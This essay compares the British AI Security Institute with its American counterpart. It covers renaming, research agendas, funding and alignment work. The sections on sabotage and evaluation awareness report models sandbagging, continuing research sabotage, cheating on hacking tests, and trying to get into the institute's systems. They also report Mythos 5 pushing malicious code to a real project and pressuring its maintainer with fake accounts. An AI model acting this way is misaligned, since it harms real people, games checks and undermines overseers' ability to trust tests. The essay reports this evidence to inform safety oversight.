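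Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, was "deeply concerned" about the change, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. AI Now objected to the AI Security Institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, arguing that advanced models add their own security weaknesses to any defense system that uses them.

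American politics may have influenced the British decision, which makes Britain an imperfect control. Kyle made his announcement days after an international AI summit in Paris, and Fortune (2025) described his statement as similar in tone to Vice President JD Vance's argument against being risk-averse about AI. The exclusion of "freedom of speech" also addresses a complaint that American Republicans made more often than British voters did.

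### The list of topics before and after

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out what the institute planned to evaluate. *Our Research Agenda* gives the institute's priorities for 2025, after the government renamed it the AI Security Institute.

| Topic | 2023 plan | 2025 agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, chemistry and biology | Yes | Yes |
| Other crime | Not separately | Yes, with its own team |
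| Safeguards against misuse | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Tests of relevant abilities | Tests, plus research on preventing it |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Yes | Yes |
| Disinformation | Yes | Mass circulation of AI-generated content |
| Wider effects on society | Democracy, trust in institutions, psychological harm | Overreliance, jobs, infrastructure, unreliable answers that harm health |
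| Privacy | Yes | Not listed |
| Biased outputs and discrimination | Yes | Not listed |

Hogarth's claim about the institute's focus was therefore only partly right. In 2023 the UK government had promised to explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. Bias, discrimination and privacy later disappeared from the list together, much as they did in the United States. But when the British and American institutes tested Claude and o1 in 2024, neither published anything on discrimination, so the renaming may have ended work that had barely begun.

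UK AISI kept the rest of its societal research. The agenda includes studies of whether people come to harm by taking a chatbot's advice on health, relationships or careers, and whether emotional attachment to AI makes them easier to manipulate. In June 2026, UK AISI released RealityTest, a benchmark in five languages that measures whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. An agency with "security" in its name can evidently still study harm to ordinary users that involves no foreign adversary, at least when the harm comes from influence or dependence rather than unequal treatment.

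The institute also says it can't publish all its methods and objectives, and it deliberately leaves the details of its chemistry and biology work out of the agenda.

### Hacking, weapons and crime

In its hacking research, the institute measures the length of the tasks AI can finish alone, defined as the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and two newer models then beat that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

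AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) brings together two years of tests on more than 30 systems. One measure is how long the institute's specialists take to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. According to the UK government, this time rose roughly 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours, but the specialists still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

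The institute wrote a set of test prompts for the criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office. The prompts ask for technical help with crimes, such as embezzling from a company without alerting its auditors. Evaluators gave reworded versions to many models, and a separate language model graded each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. This measures only whether a model complies, and the institute planned to add uplift studies.

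### The Alignment Project

AISI kept researching loss of control after it adopted security language. *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, published soon after the renaming, lists developers losing control of highly intelligent systems among the security risks AISI meant to reduce. The institute studies how people can oversee and contain AI systems they cannot fully trust, and it also works on alignment.

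The Alignment Project, which began in July 2025, pays outside researchers to work on these problems. Its aim is AI that is "beneficial, reliable and remain[s] under human control", according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*. Its early backers included:

- public bodies: the Canadian AI Safety Institute, UK Research and Innovation, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency
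- companies: Anthropic and Amazon Web Services
- private funders: Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund

Grants in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. According to AISI, the project can also offer computing power and regular advice from the institute's researchers. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reports that OpenAI's contribution of about £5.6 million helped bring total funding to more than £27 million, which was supporting 60 projects in eight countries.

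OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the money, and other developers are also funders. These companies have an interest in research that makes their products dependable, but may have less interest in research that might show they should not build some products.

British officials defended the project with the same arguments that American officials use. When the project launched, the UK government said that solving alignment would remove a barrier to adopting AI and maintain Britain's "competitive edge". AISI's *Our priority research areas* asks applicants how to design systems that do not attempt actions that threaten "our collective security". A researcher at an American agency could probably have used those words to persuade Lutnick to support the same project.

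### Sabotage, cheating and an attack on real people

CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control* (2026) reports that in 2025 the institute found models could sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test, when prompted to, but saw no evidence that they did so spontaneously. Sandbagging matters because a model that hides an ability can pass a test meant to find it.

The institute's next alignment tests looked for research sabotage, in which a model helping with AI safety research secretly spoils the work. A model might do this if training had taught it to protect its own abilities or those of its successors. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes tests of four models in simulated research jobs. The evaluators varied the purpose of the research, the model's freedom to act and whether it faced replacement. They confirmed no cases of sabotage.

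In another round, evaluators tested whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way. Mythos Preview actively continued it 7 percent of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4 percent, and Opus 4.6 3 percent, while Opus 4.7 never did. UK AISI urged caution because the tests covered few kinds of misbehavior and models were getting better at noticing when they were being tested.

The security work also produced evidence about misbehavior. In July 2026 the institute reported how often models cheated, unprompted, on its hacking tests. The rate was 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1 percent for Opus 4.7 and 7.8 percent for Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder. More capable models did not clearly cheat more, and the institute thought training methods had a large effect. The program that detected cheating could miss cases, so the true rates may be higher. In one test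 that a setup error had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems.

Later that month the institute discovered a more serious problem with a hacking exercise in which it had given models internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. In nine of 43 runs, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) concluded that the attempt had caused no real-world harm.

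The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its security, and resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). It also reran the exercise in simulation to find out why the model had behaved this way. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would hurt real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems.

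The institute set out to measure hacking ability, which is clearly a security subject. The tests also gave it some of its best evidence on loss of control, because capable agents did things nobody had asked them to do. An American tester running similar exercises could easily discover the same thing, but the public would be less likely to hear about it.

### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, is a problem for every kind of safety test, including tests for weapons and discrimination. If a model behaves well only when it thinks someone is testing it, its results will look reassuring but be poor evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

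On December 2, 2026, AISI published findings from its pre-release tests of new models in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), finds that several properties that help people notice an AI agent's misbehavior are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. In 96 percent of runs in one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技.

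A model that considers whether it is in a test has not necessarily concluded that it is, and may not act differently. The figure also needs to be compared with the rate in ordinary use. If Mythos 5.2 also considered the possibility in 95 percent of its real jobs, doing so would hardly help it distinguish those jobs from tests. If the rate were only 5 percent, it could behave well only when it was being tested.

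In its own audits, Anthropic measured more narrowly how far awareness of a test had shaped what the model did. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined each transcript, and a judge scored this influence from 1 to 10. For Mythos 5.2, 43 percent of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that the company gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. The British figures and Anthropic's are compatible, since a model can wonder whether it is being tested without that affecting its choices.

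Mythos 5's attack on a real software project shows that it is also dangerous for a model to mistake a real situation for a test, because it may then do things it would otherwise refuse to do. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behavior just because the model reasoned that nothing was real.

### Why the two programs diverged

Lutnick gave the center much the same main job as Kyle gave the British institute, though he left the word "security" out of its new name. Both test for hacking and weapons risks and have set bias aside. Only the British institute has built a large public program on alignment. The closest American equivalent is DARPA's AI Forge, which began almost a year later and mainly serves military needs. So American officials were willing to pay for this kind of research but did not give their civilian testing center the means to lead it, a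 choice the security label alone doesn't explain.

More capable models don't explain the difference either, because both institutes saw the same models improve. Funding is a much more likely explanation. The British institute has roughly six to eight times the center's budget, and Transformer reports that it has more than three times the staff. A small office that has to test for cyberattacks and weapons first may never get to alignment. The Alignment Project's fund alone equals about three years of the center's appropriation, though some of the money came from companies and the grants may run for several years.

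The British institute also has better connections inside its government, and research that takes years to produce results needs lasting sponsors. According to Transformer, the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director from September 2025 had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The White House removed one of the US center's directors after four days.

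The British institute works with AI companies, so distance from them does not explain the difference. The government announced a partnership with Anthropic on the same day as the institute's new name, and the institute has worked with Microsoft on testing since May 2026. Companies seem to find the relationship useful. Transformer found that the published safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American center with none. That may partly reflect what each body lets companies disclose, since the center has found flaws in at least one OpenAI product.

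National pride is a more plausible difference. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, so British ministers have no leading national model to promote and gain little from a chart showing that American models beat Chinese ones. This probably made it easier for Kyle to tell the institute to test models from anywhere, and left its staff free to compare open models with closed ones. If so, competition framing shaped the American center's reports on Chinese models more than security framing did.

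Britain also complicates the partisan explanation for the loss of bias research. Kyle served in a Labour government, which had no long history of opposing that research, and he still took it away from the institute. He may have wanted to please Washington, or he may have thought that a team of hacking and weapons specialists was wrong for the job. But he said where the work would go, whereas the American instructions deleted the words without reassigning the task. Kyle's letter doesn't show how much his other programs went on to spend on bias research.

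With only two countries to compare, nobody can separate the effects of money, political support and the lack of a national champion. Britain has all three, and any one of them might have been enough.

### The international network

The network that connects these institutes also dropped "safety" from its name. It launched in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Its mission statement described the members as technical organizations that aim to "advance AI safety" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

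After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. UK officials attributed the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The United States was still a member, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025).

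The network's joint work is now mainly about how to test. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes a renewed focus on the science of evaluation, and at a 2026 meeting in Seoul members kept working on shared good practice and a list of unsolved measurement problems (AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*). Governments that disagree about bias or alignment can still agree on how many times to repeat a test, and each can apply the method to whichever risks it chooses. The shared guidance therefore does not commit the American center to studying anything that Lutnick left out.
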